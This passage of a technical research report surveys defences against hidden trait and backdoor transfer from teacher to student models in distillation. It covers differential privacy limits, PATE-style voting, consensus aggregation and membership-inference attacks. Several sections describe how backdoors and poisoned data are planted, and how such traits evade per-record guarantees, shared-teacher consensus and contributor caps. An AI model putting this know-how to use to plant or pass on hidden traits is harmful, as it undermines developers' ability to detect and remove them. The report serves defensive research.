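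The limit works only for traits that come from a few records. The Pythia teacher that preferred bears had trained on about 8,000 documents, and at ε = 1 group privacy would allow a factor of e^8,000. The limit doesn't apply to a trait that comes from a system prompt, because the prompt isn't part of the training data. A teacher prompted to love owls could therefore have perfectly private weights. If the developer uses DP only during fine-tuning, the guarantee also doesn't cover traits that the base model already had.

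A developer can cover more poisoned documents by choosing a larger unit as the record. Kifer and colleagues describe the same choice in a Facebook data release about shared links. Protecting each user would have made the data less accurate, so Facebook protected each action, such as a like or a click. It added enough noise that 99% of users, who had taken relatively few actions, got close to user-level protection. In general, a guarantee of ε = 0.001 per action gives someone with 1,000 actions protection similar to ε = 1.

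In a teacher's training data, the equivalent of a user is a contributor, such as a website or an account. A developer could cap the number of documents from each contributor and protect all of a contributor's documents together. One malicious website could then have only a limited effect, however many pages it published, but someone who controlled hundreds of websites could still get around the limit. The protected unit can even be a whole teacher, if the student learns from many teachers.

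### Tests against poisoning and backdoors

Research on data poisoning shows how DP training behaves when only some records carry the harmful signal. Ma and colleagues proved that an attacker who poisons k records to reduce a non-negative loss, such as squared error, can't bring its expected value below e^(−kε) times the original. With ten poisoned records at ε = 0.1, at least about 37% of the loss remains. With 2,500 at ε = 1, the limit is practically zero, so the theorem offers no meaningful protection.

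Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, tested DP-SGD against a backdoor in image classifiers. They added a small patch to the corner of half the training images in one class and relabelled those images as another class. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, this poisoned about 2,500 images. Without a defence, the trained model gave the attacker's chosen label to 98.1% of new images with the patch and still classified 91.24% of ordinary images correctly. Increasing the noise in DP-SGD made the backdoor work less often but also reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

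The theorem can't explain this success, because 2,500 records are far too many for it. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) reports an explanation from Hong and colleagues, who found that poisoned examples tend to produce larger gradients than clean ones, pointing in different directions. Clipping therefore weakens them more than the clean ones. Jagielski and Oprea similarly argued that the protection may come from other settings of DP-SGD rather than the guarantee itself. Even so, Hong and colleagues had little success against backdoors.

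If this explanation is right, the image results are a poor guide to hidden traits. No minority of unusual examples stands out in a trait teacher's number lists. Every list may push the student slightly in the same direction, which would leave no outliers for clipping to suppress.

In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) planted a backdoor in Llama-3.2-3B while training it to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. DP-SGD suppressed the backdoor when only a few reviews were poisoned, but when 3,367 were poisoned, about 5% of the training set, the backdoor still worked 97–99% of the time. In hidden trait transfer, all the training examples are usually affected.

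Noise also fails when the harmful signal doesn't come from the protected records. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes an attack on federated learning, in which many clients train a model on their own data and a central server combines their updates. In this attack, the server plants a backdoor. When clients training Llama-3.1-8B added DP-style noise to their updates and also hid the individual updates from the server, the backdoor still worked every time, and the model became much worse at its ordinary task. The paper describes this noise as light, not a full DP defence. But more noise would only have better protected the clients' data, which wasn't the source of the backdoor. A student that uses DP-SGD with an untrusted teacher is in a similar position.

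Clipping the teacher's signal instead of the student's gradients has also had limited success. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment by Luo and colleagues in which a clean student learned from a backdoored teacher on prompts that included the trigger. Capping the log-ratios between the two models' probabilities delayed the backdoor's transfer in some Qwen2.5 models but didn't reliably prevent it as training went on. This fits the idea that updates in a consistent direction add up over a long enough training run, even when the size of each is limited.

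### Guarantees for a property of the whole dataset

Other definitions of privacy protect exactly what ordinary DP leaves exposed. Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2021), in *Attribute Privacy*, picture a dataset as a table with one row per person and one column per attribute, such as income. DP protects the rows. Attribute privacy protects a fact about a column, such as whether the average income is above or below $50,000. It requires that

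Pr[M(X) ∈ T | a] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(X) ∈ T | b] + δ

where X is the dataset, T is any set of possible results, and a and b are two conflicting facts that the data owner wants to make hard to tell apart. The inequality looks like the one for DP, but it compares two kinds of dataset that may differ in every row.

Zhang and colleagues define one privacy guarantee for facts about a dataset and another for facts about the distribution that produced it. A hospital might want to hide how many of its patients have a disease, even if it doesn't mind people knowing how common the disease is in general. A company might want to hide which population its customers come from. A teacher's trait is closer to the second case, because it affects the distribution from which all the training examples come.

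In distillation, a could be "the teacher prefers owls" and b "the teacher has no favourite animal". If the released data met this definition with a small ε, no student could learn much about which was true, even from a million examples. This is an inference from the definition, since Zhang and colleagues studied statistics about tables, not language models. The approach also has a serious practical problem, because the developer has to name the trait in advance and a hidden trait is most dangerous when nobody suspects it.

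Wang, Lin and Fanti (2024), in *Statistic Maximal Leakage*, point out that adding random noise that averages zero to each record hides the individual values but leaves the dataset's mean easy to estimate. A mechanism for attribute privacy has to hide the mean as well. To do so, it may have to make two whole distributions look alike, even in ways unrelated to the secret. Wang and colleagues measure this distortion as the distance between the original and released distributions, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the worst case, existing mechanisms for attribute and distribution privacy reach 1, so the released data no longer resemble the original.

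Wang and colleagues propose a method for hiding one known fact. It groups similar distributions into bins and releases the same substitute for every distribution in a bin, much like rounding a number. On a real tabular dataset, this damaged the data less than a mechanism for attribute privacy did. For a language model, the equivalent might be to replace the teacher's slightly unusual number frequencies with standard ones. That could work for a preference carried by number frequencies, but there is no obvious standard version of an answer to a medical question.

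### The loss of capability

Large language models still lose substantial capability when trained with DP. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tested whether fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B with DP-SGD, at ε between 4 and 16, would stop a hidden backdoor from revealing the training data. DP-SGD greatly reduced the theft, but the model's accuracy in maths fell by 67–91%. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026), DP-SGD at ε = 4 stopped the attack completely, but on tasks where the model had to learn a new ability, it removed over half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

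In both cases the guarantee protected single records and was too weak to limit a trait spread over thousands of them. A student trained with this much noise might well show less of a hidden trait, but only because it learned less overall. As with noisy outputs, skills found in only a few examples would probably disappear before the trait did.

Distillation can recover some of the loss. At ε = 2, the method of Khadem and colleagues gave the student a perplexity of 41.68 on Yelp reviews (lower is better). The best earlier method, which trained the teacher with DP and had it write synthetic reviews for the student, reached 44.15. On patent abstracts, the perplexities were 30.63 and 32.43. But the newer method does better because its privacy guarantee doesn't cover the teacher. Of the two, only the earlier method would limit a trait planted in the teacher by a few private records.

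When the teacher is trained with DP, the main loss of accuracy happens once, during that training. *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models* (2025) tested this on assigning diagnosis codes to medical notes, distilling a teacher with 3 billion parameters, trained under DP, into a student with 1 billion. At ε = 6, the teacher had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and wrongly assigned codes) of 0.321 and the student 0.330. At ε = 2, both scored about 0.217. Distillation therefore caused almost no loss, but tightening the teacher's guarantee from ε = 6 to ε = 2 lowered the student's score by about a third. Even ε = 2 gives only weak protection against a group of poisoned records, since the guarantee allows five of them to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000.

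## Combining several teachers

A differential privacy guarantee can limit what a teacher passes on if the protected record is the whole teacher. The guarantee then limits how much replacing one of, say, 250 teachers can affect the student. Unlike a guarantee for single training examples, it holds even if the replaced teacher's trait affects everything it writes. But it requires many teachers, and most of them must lack the trait.

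### A noisy vote

Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE). They wanted to protect people in sensitive datasets, such as hospital patients. The method has five steps:

1. Split the sensitive data into n parts with no records in common.
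2. Train a separate teacher on each part.
3. Show every teacher the same unlabelled example and count the votes for each label.
4. Add a random number to each count, drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/γ (the average size of the noise).
5. Release only the label with the highest noisy count. The student trains on these labels and never sees the counts or the teachers.

Replacing one teacher moves at most one vote from one label to another, so each released label has a privacy guarantee of ε = 2γ with respect to any one teacher. The proof holds however the replaced teacher votes, so it also covers a teacher with a hidden trait, even if the trait comes from a system prompt.

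Suppose ten teachers vote on the next number in a list, and the only candidates are 412 and 507. With γ = 0.5, the noise is about two votes in size. Of the first nine teachers, six choose 412 and three choose 507. The tenth would choose 412, but a preference for owls changes its vote to 507.

| Tenth teacher | Votes for 412 | Votes for 507 | Chance that 507 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the trait | 7 | 3 | 13.5% |
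| With the trait | 6 | 4 | 27.6% |

The biased teacher doubles the chance of 507, which is within the permitted factor of e¹, or about 2.72. Without noise, 412 would win both times. But if the other nine teachers had split 5 to 4 in favor of 412, the biased vote would turn a 6–4 win into a tie. The noise prevents a single teacher from deciding such a close vote outright.

Ten teachers are too few for a strong guarantee. Papernot and colleagues used γ = 0.05, which means noise of about 20 votes. With that much noise, 507 would win 45% of the time even with only three votes. With 250 teachers and a lead of 150 votes, a runner-up would win only about 0.1% of the time. When their teachers classified digits, the top answer typically led by at least that much.

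The 250 teachers each trained on so little data that their accuracy on MNIST averaged only 83.86%. The student reached 98.00% after training on 100 labels from the teachers' vote and on other, unlabeled digits, compared with 99.18% for a network trained on all the data. On photographs of house numbers, a student reached 90.66% with 1,000 labels but only 82.72% with 500, compared with 92.80% without privacy protection.

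Nobody appears to have tested PATE against hidden traits. A student that receives only 100 labels would probably pick up little of a trait anyway, because it has so few examples to learn from.

### The cost of every token

Each released answer uses up some of the guarantee. For T answers, Papernot and colleagues give a total of

ε = 4Tγ² + 2γ√(2T ln(1/δ))

A language model makes one such choice for every token. The table gives the total for γ = 0.05 and δ = 0.000001.

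| Tokens generated | Total ε for one teacher |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 26.6 |
| 10,000 | 153 |
| 100,000 | 1,166 |

A typical owl experiment is about the size shown in the last row. Keeping its total privacy loss at ε = 1 would require noise of about 3,400 votes. Even if the winning token always led by 60% of the votes, a developer would need roughly 30,000 teachers to release that token 99% of the time.

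Papernot and colleagues also developed a tighter analysis, which assigns less privacy loss to a label when the teachers agree overwhelmingly. It reduced the bound on total privacy loss for 1,000 house-number labels from about 26 to 8.19. But teachers agree much less often about text, where many different next tokens can be acceptable. If 250 teachers each choose at random among 100 equally good numbers, each number receives 2.5 votes on average, far less than the noise added to the vote counts.

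*Hot PATE* (Cohen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by having all the teachers use the same random numbers. At each position, the system draws a random number u_j from an exponential distribution for every token j, and each teacher votes for the token with the largest p_j / u_j. Suppose a teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the draws are 1.2, 0.4 and 0.9. The ratios are 0.42, 0.75 and 0.22, so it votes for the second token. A teacher with slightly different probabilities would usually vote for the same one. Because the draws are exponential, each teacher still samples from its own probabilities.

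The researchers tested this with 10,000 prompts to Llama-3-8B, treating each prompt as a teacher. Each prompt listed the same 100 numbers plus one private number of its own. The researchers measured how many votes they could require before releasing a number while still passing on 20% of the votes. They could require 2,000 votes when the teachers used shared randomness, but at most 250 when the teachers voted independently. A trait held by a single teacher would have far too few votes to pass, just as a private number would.

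### Private text without a vote

Using prompts as teachers also saves memory. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) explains that PATE-style text generation requires training more than 30 models and loading them all at once. Newer methods instead give one model many prompts, each containing a different private document, and combine the resulting logits.

Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, start from z_pub, the logits that the model produces without any private document. For B documents with logits z_i, they compute

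z̄ = z_pub + (1 / B) Σ clip_C(z_i − z_pub)

where clip_C limits every difference to between −C and C. One document can therefore shift a logit by at most C / B. The method then samples a token from z̄ at temperature τ. As *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) explains for a similar method, the randomness of sampling already provides privacy, so no extra noise is necessary. Over T tokens, the privacy loss is at most

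ρ = TC² / (2B²τ²)

where ρ is a measure that converts to ε. Doubling the number of tokens doubles the loss, while doubling the number of documents cuts it to a quarter.

Vinod and colleagues tested their method, InvisibleInk, on hospital discharge notes at ε = 10. They measured how closely the generated texts, as a collection, resembled real ones, using a score called MAUVE. InvisibleInk scored about 71–74% with 8 to 16 model calls per token. An earlier method by Amin and colleagues scored about 70–72% with 64 to 128 calls. But the model scored 68.56% without any private notes, so the notes added only a few points. Good results took about four to eight times as much computation as ordinary generation. *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that generating text this way still produces lower-quality text than private fine-tuning.

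The figure of ε = 10 would not apply to a set of teachers. Each hospital note influenced only one synthetic text, so privacy losses didn't accumulate across texts, but a teacher in a distillation project would help generate every text. If the same teachers generated all 1,000 texts, the total privacy loss for each teacher would be roughly ε = 1,600 by the standard conversion.

Averaging also weakens a trait without removing it. A shift of 0.02 in one teacher's logits is too small for clipping at C = 1 to affect, and averaging with seven clean teachers reduces it to 0.0025. By the formula for independent noise, a student would then need 64 times as many examples to detect the trait equally clearly. *Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference* (2025) uses the median of the logits instead of their mean. This should resist a single biased teacher better, because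 one extreme value barely moves a median, but nobody appears to have tested it on traits either.

### Keeping only what the sources agree on

Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Consensus for Mitigating Hidden Behaviors from LLM Fine-Tuning*, directly tested combining models as a defense against hidden traits. They fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each source's data and combine the copies' probabilities at every token. Their method gives no differential privacy guarantee, but it aims to remove a trait that only some sources carry, whereas averaging would only dilute it.

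They propose two main rules. The minimum rule gives each token the lowest probability that any copy assigns to it. The base-relative rule compares each copy with the base model. If all the copies raise a token's probability, the rule applies the smallest increase, and if they all lower it, the rule applies the smallest decrease. Otherwise it keeps the base model's probability. Both rules then rescale the results to add up to one.

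The table applies the rules to the three-token example from the start of the report, where a trait raises the second logit from 1 to 1.1. The clean copy happens to match the base model.

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean copy | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Copy with the trait | 64.9% | 26.4% | 8.8% |
| Average | 65.7% | 25.4% | 8.9% |
| Minimum rule | 66.1% | 24.9% | 8.9% |
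| Base-relative rule | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

The average keeps half the trait's shift. The minimum rule keeps about a quarter of it because of the rescaling, and the base-relative rule removes it. Real copies also drift accidentally from the base model. If these changes were independent, two copies would move a token in the same direction half the time, but five would do so only one time in sixteen. Combining more copies should therefore block more of the accidental changes that could carry a trait.

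Narang and colleagues tested hidden traits using Qwen3-8B and two data sources. One source contained number lists from a teacher that preferred pandas, and the other contained lists from a teacher that preferred eagles. Both also trained the model to end its answers with a joke, the useful behaviour in this test. Pooling the data or averaging the weights kept the jokes but did not eliminate the animal preferences. With the base-relative rule, the model ended 88.3% of its answers to the joke prompts with a joke. It named pandas and eagles a combined 1.56 percentage points more often than the base model did, a difference small enough to be chance.

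The rules act only while the models are answering. As Egan and colleagues point out, they don't prevent a model from learning the trait from any one dataset, so each copy still has its source's preference when used alone.

The combined answers can also serve as training data. Narang and colleagues trained a fresh student on 4,416 answers generated with the base-relative rule. The student ended 86.17% of its answers with a joke, and its excess preference for the two animals was only 0.55 points. This is the most direct evidence that combining sources can stop a hidden trait from reaching a student. But it comes from one student and a small dataset, and other traits have become much clearer with tens of thousands of examples.

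### Harmful advice and useful skills

It is hard to tell from a joke at the end of an answer how much ability a model loses to a defence, so Narang and colleagues trained six copies of Qwen2.5-7B to recognise what users of a voice assistant wanted. They also trained three of the copies on harmful medical advice and the other three on sound advice. They then combined four copies at a time, including one, two or three trained on harmful advice. The harmful advice was visible in the data, so this was not hidden trait transfer, but the experiment shows how the rules behave as the number of bad sources increases.

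They also tested a quorum rule, which uses the third-highest of the four probabilities for each token. The table gives the number of harmful answers to 80 medical questions.

| Bad sources out of four | Pooled data | Averaged weights | Quorum of three | Minimum rule | Base-relative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 19 | 19 | 13 | 13 | 4 |
| 3 | 34 | 29 | 36 | 13 | 3 |

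The quorum worked best with one bad source and failed with three, because three bad copies could satisfy it on their own. The base-relative rule kept working because a single clean copy is enough to block a change. The three bad copies came from the same dataset with different random seeds, so the test doesn't cover bad sources that differ from one another.

On the main task, identifying the user's intent, the base-relative rule was correct in about 87% of cases, compared with 85–86% for pooled data and 66% for the base model. Its F1 scores for extracting details such as dates and names were about 72%, somewhat below the quorum's scores of about 76%. Students trained on its answers kept nearly the same intent accuracy and gave harmful advice in two to four of the 80 answers.

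Training a student doesn't always preserve the protection so well. In a separate test with five bad sources and one good one, 5 of 320 answers produced with the base-relative rule contained harmful medical advice, compared with 12 from the student trained on the rule's output. The student also ended fewer answers with a joke, 203 compared with 251 under the rule.

Strict agreement can also discard a skill that the sources express differently. When one source introduced its jokes with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:", only 5 of 128 answers generated under the minimum rule contained either marker. Narang and colleagues then let similar continuations support each other even if they began with different words, which raised the number to 111. A student trained on these answers produced a marker in 110. This fix generates extra text at every token, and all the rules must run every copy for each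 token. Later users avoid that computation by using the student.

### When the teachers share the trait

All these methods assume that the trait is less common among the sources than the skill. An honest majority is the usual version of this condition. A plain vote needs most teachers to vote as they would without the trait. Narang and colleagues give a more precise condition for a quorum of q sources:

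number of sources with the trait < q ≤ number of sources with the skill

With three bad sources out of four, the quorum q must be 4, so the quorum of three failed. A unanimous rule needs only one clean source, but every source must teach the skill. When the researchers removed the jokes from one of four sources, unanimous rules lost the jokes and a quorum of three restored most of them.

Counting independent sources can be difficult because one attacker can pose as several suppliers, and honest suppliers can unknowingly sell data from the same teacher. For example, if a developer buys datasets from five companies that all used the same chatbot to write them, the developer effectively has one source. If that chatbot has a hidden preference, all five datasets may push the student towards it.

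The work of Egan and colleagues suggests that when the sources share a teacher, consensus would select for that teacher's trait. The trait stays nearly the same across the teacher's datasets while the tasks vary, so averaging the resulting updates cancels much of what is specific to each task but keeps the trait. Egan and colleagues use agreement between updates to find a trait, whereas Narang and colleagues use agreement between sources to decide what to keep. The right use depends on whether the sources share a teacher.

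PATE has the same weakness. If one upstream teacher influenced all 250 teachers, removing its trait could change all 250 votes. A guarantee of ε = 1 for one teacher would then allow a factor of e^250, which is too large to give any useful protection. Sharing random numbers wouldn't help, because Cohen and colleagues designed their method to pass on any token that enough teachers support, however small the probability each gives it, and so it would also pass on a faint trait that all the teachers share.

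A shared base model is a problem even when the fine-tuning data are independent. If the base model already has the trait, most of its copies will too, and their votes will favor it. The base-relative rule can also restore such a trait. If fine-tuning removed it from two copies but strengthened it in a third, the copies would disagree and the rule would revert to the base model's probabilities.

Teachers from different base models might avoid part of this problem. If a preference for owls shifts different numbers in each base model, a vote could cancel the shifts even when all the teachers share that preference. Nobody appears to have tested this. Using different base models would not help with traits carried by related words, because the same trait can make all the teachers produce those words more often.

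## What membership-inference attacks reveal about distillation

PATE trains a student so that nobody has to release the teachers, but its privacy guarantee comes from the noise added to the teachers' votes. Some privacy researchers proposed distillation alone as a defence. A hospital could train a teacher on patient records, use it to label public data, and release only a student trained on those labels. The student would not be trained on any patient records, so it seemed unlikely to reveal one.

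The same reasoning suggests that a student model can't acquire a preference for owls from lists of numbers. Researchers have used membership-inference attacks for years to test the privacy version of this reasoning.

### From a loss threshold to a likelihood ratio

Training lowers a model's loss on its training examples, so the simplest attack, which Yeom and colleagues introduced, guesses that an example was in the training set if the model's loss on it is below a threshold. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tested this attack on an image classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10. The attack was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. But on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack treats as the most likely members, it was right only 48% of the time. Some images are so easy that any good model has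 a low loss on them, even if it wasn't trained on them.

Their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, corrects for how easy each example is. The attacker trains many shadow models that imitate the target, half with the example in their training data and half without it. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) gives the score that the attacker computes for each model:

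φ = log(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The scores in each half roughly follow a Gaussian distribution, so the attacker can compare how well the two halves explain the target's score:

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ; μ_out, σ_out²)

Suppose the target gives the correct label a probability of 98.9% on two photographs, so each scores 4.5 and a single loss threshold would treat them alike. On an ordinary photograph, shadow models average 4.6 if they trained on it and 4.4 if they didn't, with a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the score isn't evidence either way. On a strange photograph, the averages are 4 and 2 with the same standard deviation, and the ratio is e³, or about 20, in favor of the target having trained on it.

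Carlini and colleagues also argue for judging attacks by how many members they find while wrongly flagging very few non-members, rather than by average accuracy. An attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about the rest has the same average accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time about everybody, but only the first is dangerous. By their measure, LiRA did about ten times better than earlier attacks. Many papers instead report the AUC, the chance that an attack scores a random member above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

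### Leaks from a student that never saw the data

In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) adapted LiRA, a membership-inference attack, to distillation. They tested it on CIFAR-10 images, WikiText103 text, Purchase100 shopping records and Texas100 hospital records. For CIFAR-10, they removed 5,275 duplicates, then gave 30,000 images to the teacher and the remaining 14,725 to the student. The attacker knew the student's training data but could query only the student. To calibrate the attack, the researchers repeated the process with shadow teachers and shadow students.

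Distillation lowered the attack's average accuracy, but for many examples, attacking the student worked almost as well as attacking the teacher. For the least protected 5% of examples, attack accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 5 on Purchase100 and 4 on Texas100.

A second attack used only the teacher's answers to the student's training inputs, without querying any model on the example being tested. For one photograph of a red parrot, the attack correctly determined whether it was in the teacher's training set 73% of the time, using the teacher's predictions on ten other images. Only two of those images showed birds. The other eight had similar red colours, and training on the parrot had made the teacher slightly more likely to mistake them for birds.

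The parrot was unusually exposed. Across CIFAR-10, the indirect attack found only about 0.1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, and it did no better than chance until the researchers restricted it to the most informative images and to the logit for the target's own label. Attacking the finished student worked better, although the student had learned all it knew about the private data from the same teacher answers that the indirect attack used. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that training a student interpolates between those answers, which makes the information easier to find. Something similar may happen with hidden traits, since classifiers barely detected a trait in number lists from which students readily learned it.

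Several conditions made the leak worse. Putting the near-duplicates back into the student's data made the matching teacher examples more exposed. Mislabelled examples in the teacher's training data made other examples easier to detect, and this extra exposure carried over fully to the student. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 4 increased the number of members the attack found roughly fourfold at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, probably because flatter probabilities reveal more about the teacher's smaller logits.

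### Records in distilled language models

Language models leak in the same way. *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) compared six distillation methods, dividing 11,000 instruction-following examples equally between teacher and student. For every method, the best of seven attacks reached an AUC of at least 0.60 on a GPT-2 student and at least 0.64 on an OPT student. The highest AUC was 0.83. Smaller students leaked less but were also less capable. The smallest OPT student kept 83% of the teacher's performance, and the largest kept 98%.

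Training students on the teacher's text was worse for privacy than most alternatives. In the OPT models, attacks on these students found about two-thirds more members than attacks on other students, at a 1% false-positive rate. Zhang and colleagues think this happens because the teacher repeats private sentences in its answers, and the student then trains on them.

In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) measured verbatim copying. They distilled a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters into one with 1.4 billion, using a million web passages. The student could complete 0.07% of the passages word for word, compared with 0.17% for a model of the same size trained on them directly. The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that the directly trained model hadn't, and the student inherited only 18 of them. A student trained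 on text the teacher generated inherited 50. But the researchers distilled with the same passages the teacher had trained on, so this experiment doesn't test whether a student can leak data it never saw.

The result for machine translation was less reassuring. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, trained students on a teacher's translations. The students exactly reproduced 3.4% more of the original human translations than models of the same size trained directly on those originals. Cui, Zhang and Pei (2025), in *On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation*, compared 12 teacher-student pairs and found no consistent difference in vulnerability. But they chose the attack thresholds at random, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant.

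How much leakage a membership-inference attack detects depends heavily on the attack's strength. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token. Only the teacher is given the private reference answer. On one maths student, a loss threshold applied to the reference answer had an AUC of 0.516. A stronger attack sampled fresh answers from the student, compared the student's probability for each token with those of eight models trained without the record, and reached 0.916. Across 15 students, this attack averaged 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the best existing attack on each.

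A record leaves a detectable trace at only a small share of tokens. In the maths experiment, the student gave a higher probability than all eight comparison models at only 7% of tokens, so averaging over the whole answer hid the difference. *OP-Print* (Li and Wang, 2026) reports a similar pattern when a model served as its own teacher. Standard attacks stayed near chance, while attacks designed for the method reached AUCs of about 0.55 to 0.61. The useful evidence came mostly from tokens where the model was uncertain.

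A teacher's probabilities can even carry memorised facts that follow no pattern. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained a small network to memorise points on a plane, each randomly assigned one of three labels. They gave a student the teacher's probabilities for 60% of the points. On the other 40%, the student matched the random labels about half the time, compared with about 30% for a student trained on the labels alone. In some experiments with more informative data, students recovered the held-out labels perfectly because they had enough probabilities to reconstruct the teacher's whole function. A student that copies a teacher this closely would presumably copy its traits too.

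### Hidden scores and label-only attacks

Many attacks rely on a model's probabilities, so some defences alter those probabilities before release. *MemGuard* (2019) adds noise to a classifier's confidence scores. The noise is chosen to mislead an attacker without changing the predicted label. The tested attacks became less accurate as MemGuard added more noise.

Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, got around this by ignoring the scores. They shifted, rotated or otherwise altered an image and checked whether the predicted label changed. A model tends to keep its label for longer on images it trained on. In a two-class linear model the reason is exact. If the model's confidence is h(x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ is the logistic function, then the distance from x to the boundary between the classes is

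|w·x + b| / ‖w‖ = |σ⁻¹(h(x))| / ‖w‖

The distance an image must move before its label changes gives the confidence score, up to a constant factor. An attack that uses this distance matched earlier attacks that used the full scores, and MemGuard barely affected it. It also defeated a defence that trains the model to resist a particular attack. Only training with differential privacy, as in DP-SGD, or a strong penalty on large weights reduced the leak substantially.

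These attacks have limits. The researchers used small training sets that the models overfit heavily, and *OSLO* (2024) notes that label-only attacks usually need many queries and find few members at low false-positive rates. But the survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021) reports that Song and Mittal still detected members using simple measures computed from MemGuard's altered scores.

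Language models show the same weakness. When Lu and colleagues gave their attack only the student's most probable next token, it still achieved AUCs between 0.66 and 0.85. Masking the scores hid a record's effect on the model from one kind of attack but did not remove that effect. Similarly, a provider that adds noise to a teacher's logits or withholds most of them leaves any hidden trait in the teacher, and the teacher's text can still transmit it.

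### One record and a shared disposition

Membership is a fact about one example, while a trait can influence everything a teacher writes. This difference reverses the effect of a larger dataset. Suppose a student learns a single number, the average of N records, and each record is the trait's shift d plus an individual error with standard deviation s. Including one particular record moves the average by about s / N, while the errors in the other records make it vary by about s / √N. The record therefore stands out by

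(s / N) / (s / √N) = 1 / √N

The trait stands out by d√N / s, as in the earlier calculation for noisy outputs. With d = 0.02 and s = 1, the two ratios are:

| Records | One record's effect divided by noise | Trait's effect divided by noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 20 |

Real attacks do much better than the figures in the middle column, because a network has millions of weights in which a record can leave a trace, but the trend still seems to hold. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that all their attacks weakened as the training set grew, whereas Dong and colleagues found that an "evil" trait became much stronger as theirs grew.

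A low attack score is no evidence that a student is free of a trait. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* reports that LiRA's success closely follows the ratio between a model's loss on new examples and its loss on training examples. A student trained on a million lists from an owl-loving teacher should predict that teacher's new lists almost as well as the ones it trained on. Its ratio would be close to 1 and the attack would probably fail. The student could still prefer owls, because the preference is part of what all the lists have in common and learning it is a form of generalisation.

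The same caution applies to defences that pass a membership test. Lu and colleagues trained students with a version of DP-SGD for low-rank adapters at ε ≈ 8. This reduced their attack's AUC to about 0.5, but it also cut the gain from distillation from 5 percentage points to 1.7 in maths, and from 4 points to almost nothing in medical questions. The training made individual records hard to identify, but the test didn't measure any disposition shared across the teacher's answers.

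Some measures may help against one problem and worsen the other. Releasing text instead of probabilities greatly weakened complicated traits in *Beyond Owls*, but in the experiment by Borkar and colleagues, students trained on text inherited more of the teacher's memorised passages. Deleting examples works better for memorised records than for traits, because a trait spread across every number list can't be removed by deleting a few passages. When Borkar and colleagues removed the 706 passages their student had memorised and then repeated the distillation, the new student memorised only four.

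Releasing only text also tends to filter out rare content. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) tested whether someone who sees only a model's synthetic text can detect records planted in its training data. The more improbable the planted record, the less it influenced the text and the harder it was to detect. This effect would not filter out a trait that shifts the teacher's common outputs.

Other lessons from membership inference do apply to hidden trait transfer. In both cases, a student can learn something from a teacher without seeing the data the teacher learned it from. Weak tests are also misleading in both cases. A loss threshold missed records that a better attack found, and asking a student about its favourite animal under the wrong system prompt can miss a preference.

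Property inference, which Carlini and colleagues distinguish from membership inference, is a closer counterpart to trait detection. An attacker uses it to learn a fact about a whole dataset, such as whether the computers that produced a set of logs had a particular security patch. To test for a trait in the same way, an auditor could train some shadow students on a teacher with the trait and others on a control teacher, then see which group the suspect student resembles. The auditor would have to know which trait to look for. Egan and colleagues' method doesn't require this, but it assumes that the trait appears consistently across tasks, and they haven't tested it on backdoors. It could miss a backdoor that appears only on rare prompts, much as an average over all tokens can miss a single record.

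## Starting the student from different weights

Most of the experiments so far started the student from the teacher's own base model. A developer can start it somewhere else instead. Unlike noise or truncation, this leaves the teacher's outputs alone, so the student still learns from clean answers. Researchers disagree about how well it stops hidden traits, partly because "a different initialization" can mean any of four things:

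1. Random weights. The student has never trained on anything and has to learn even basic language from the teacher.
2. Another seed of the same recipe. The student's base model has the same architecture as the teacher's, but its pretraining began from other random weights or used the text in another order.
3. Another model family. The base models come from different developers, as with Qwen and Llama, and usually differ in architecture, training data and tokenizer.
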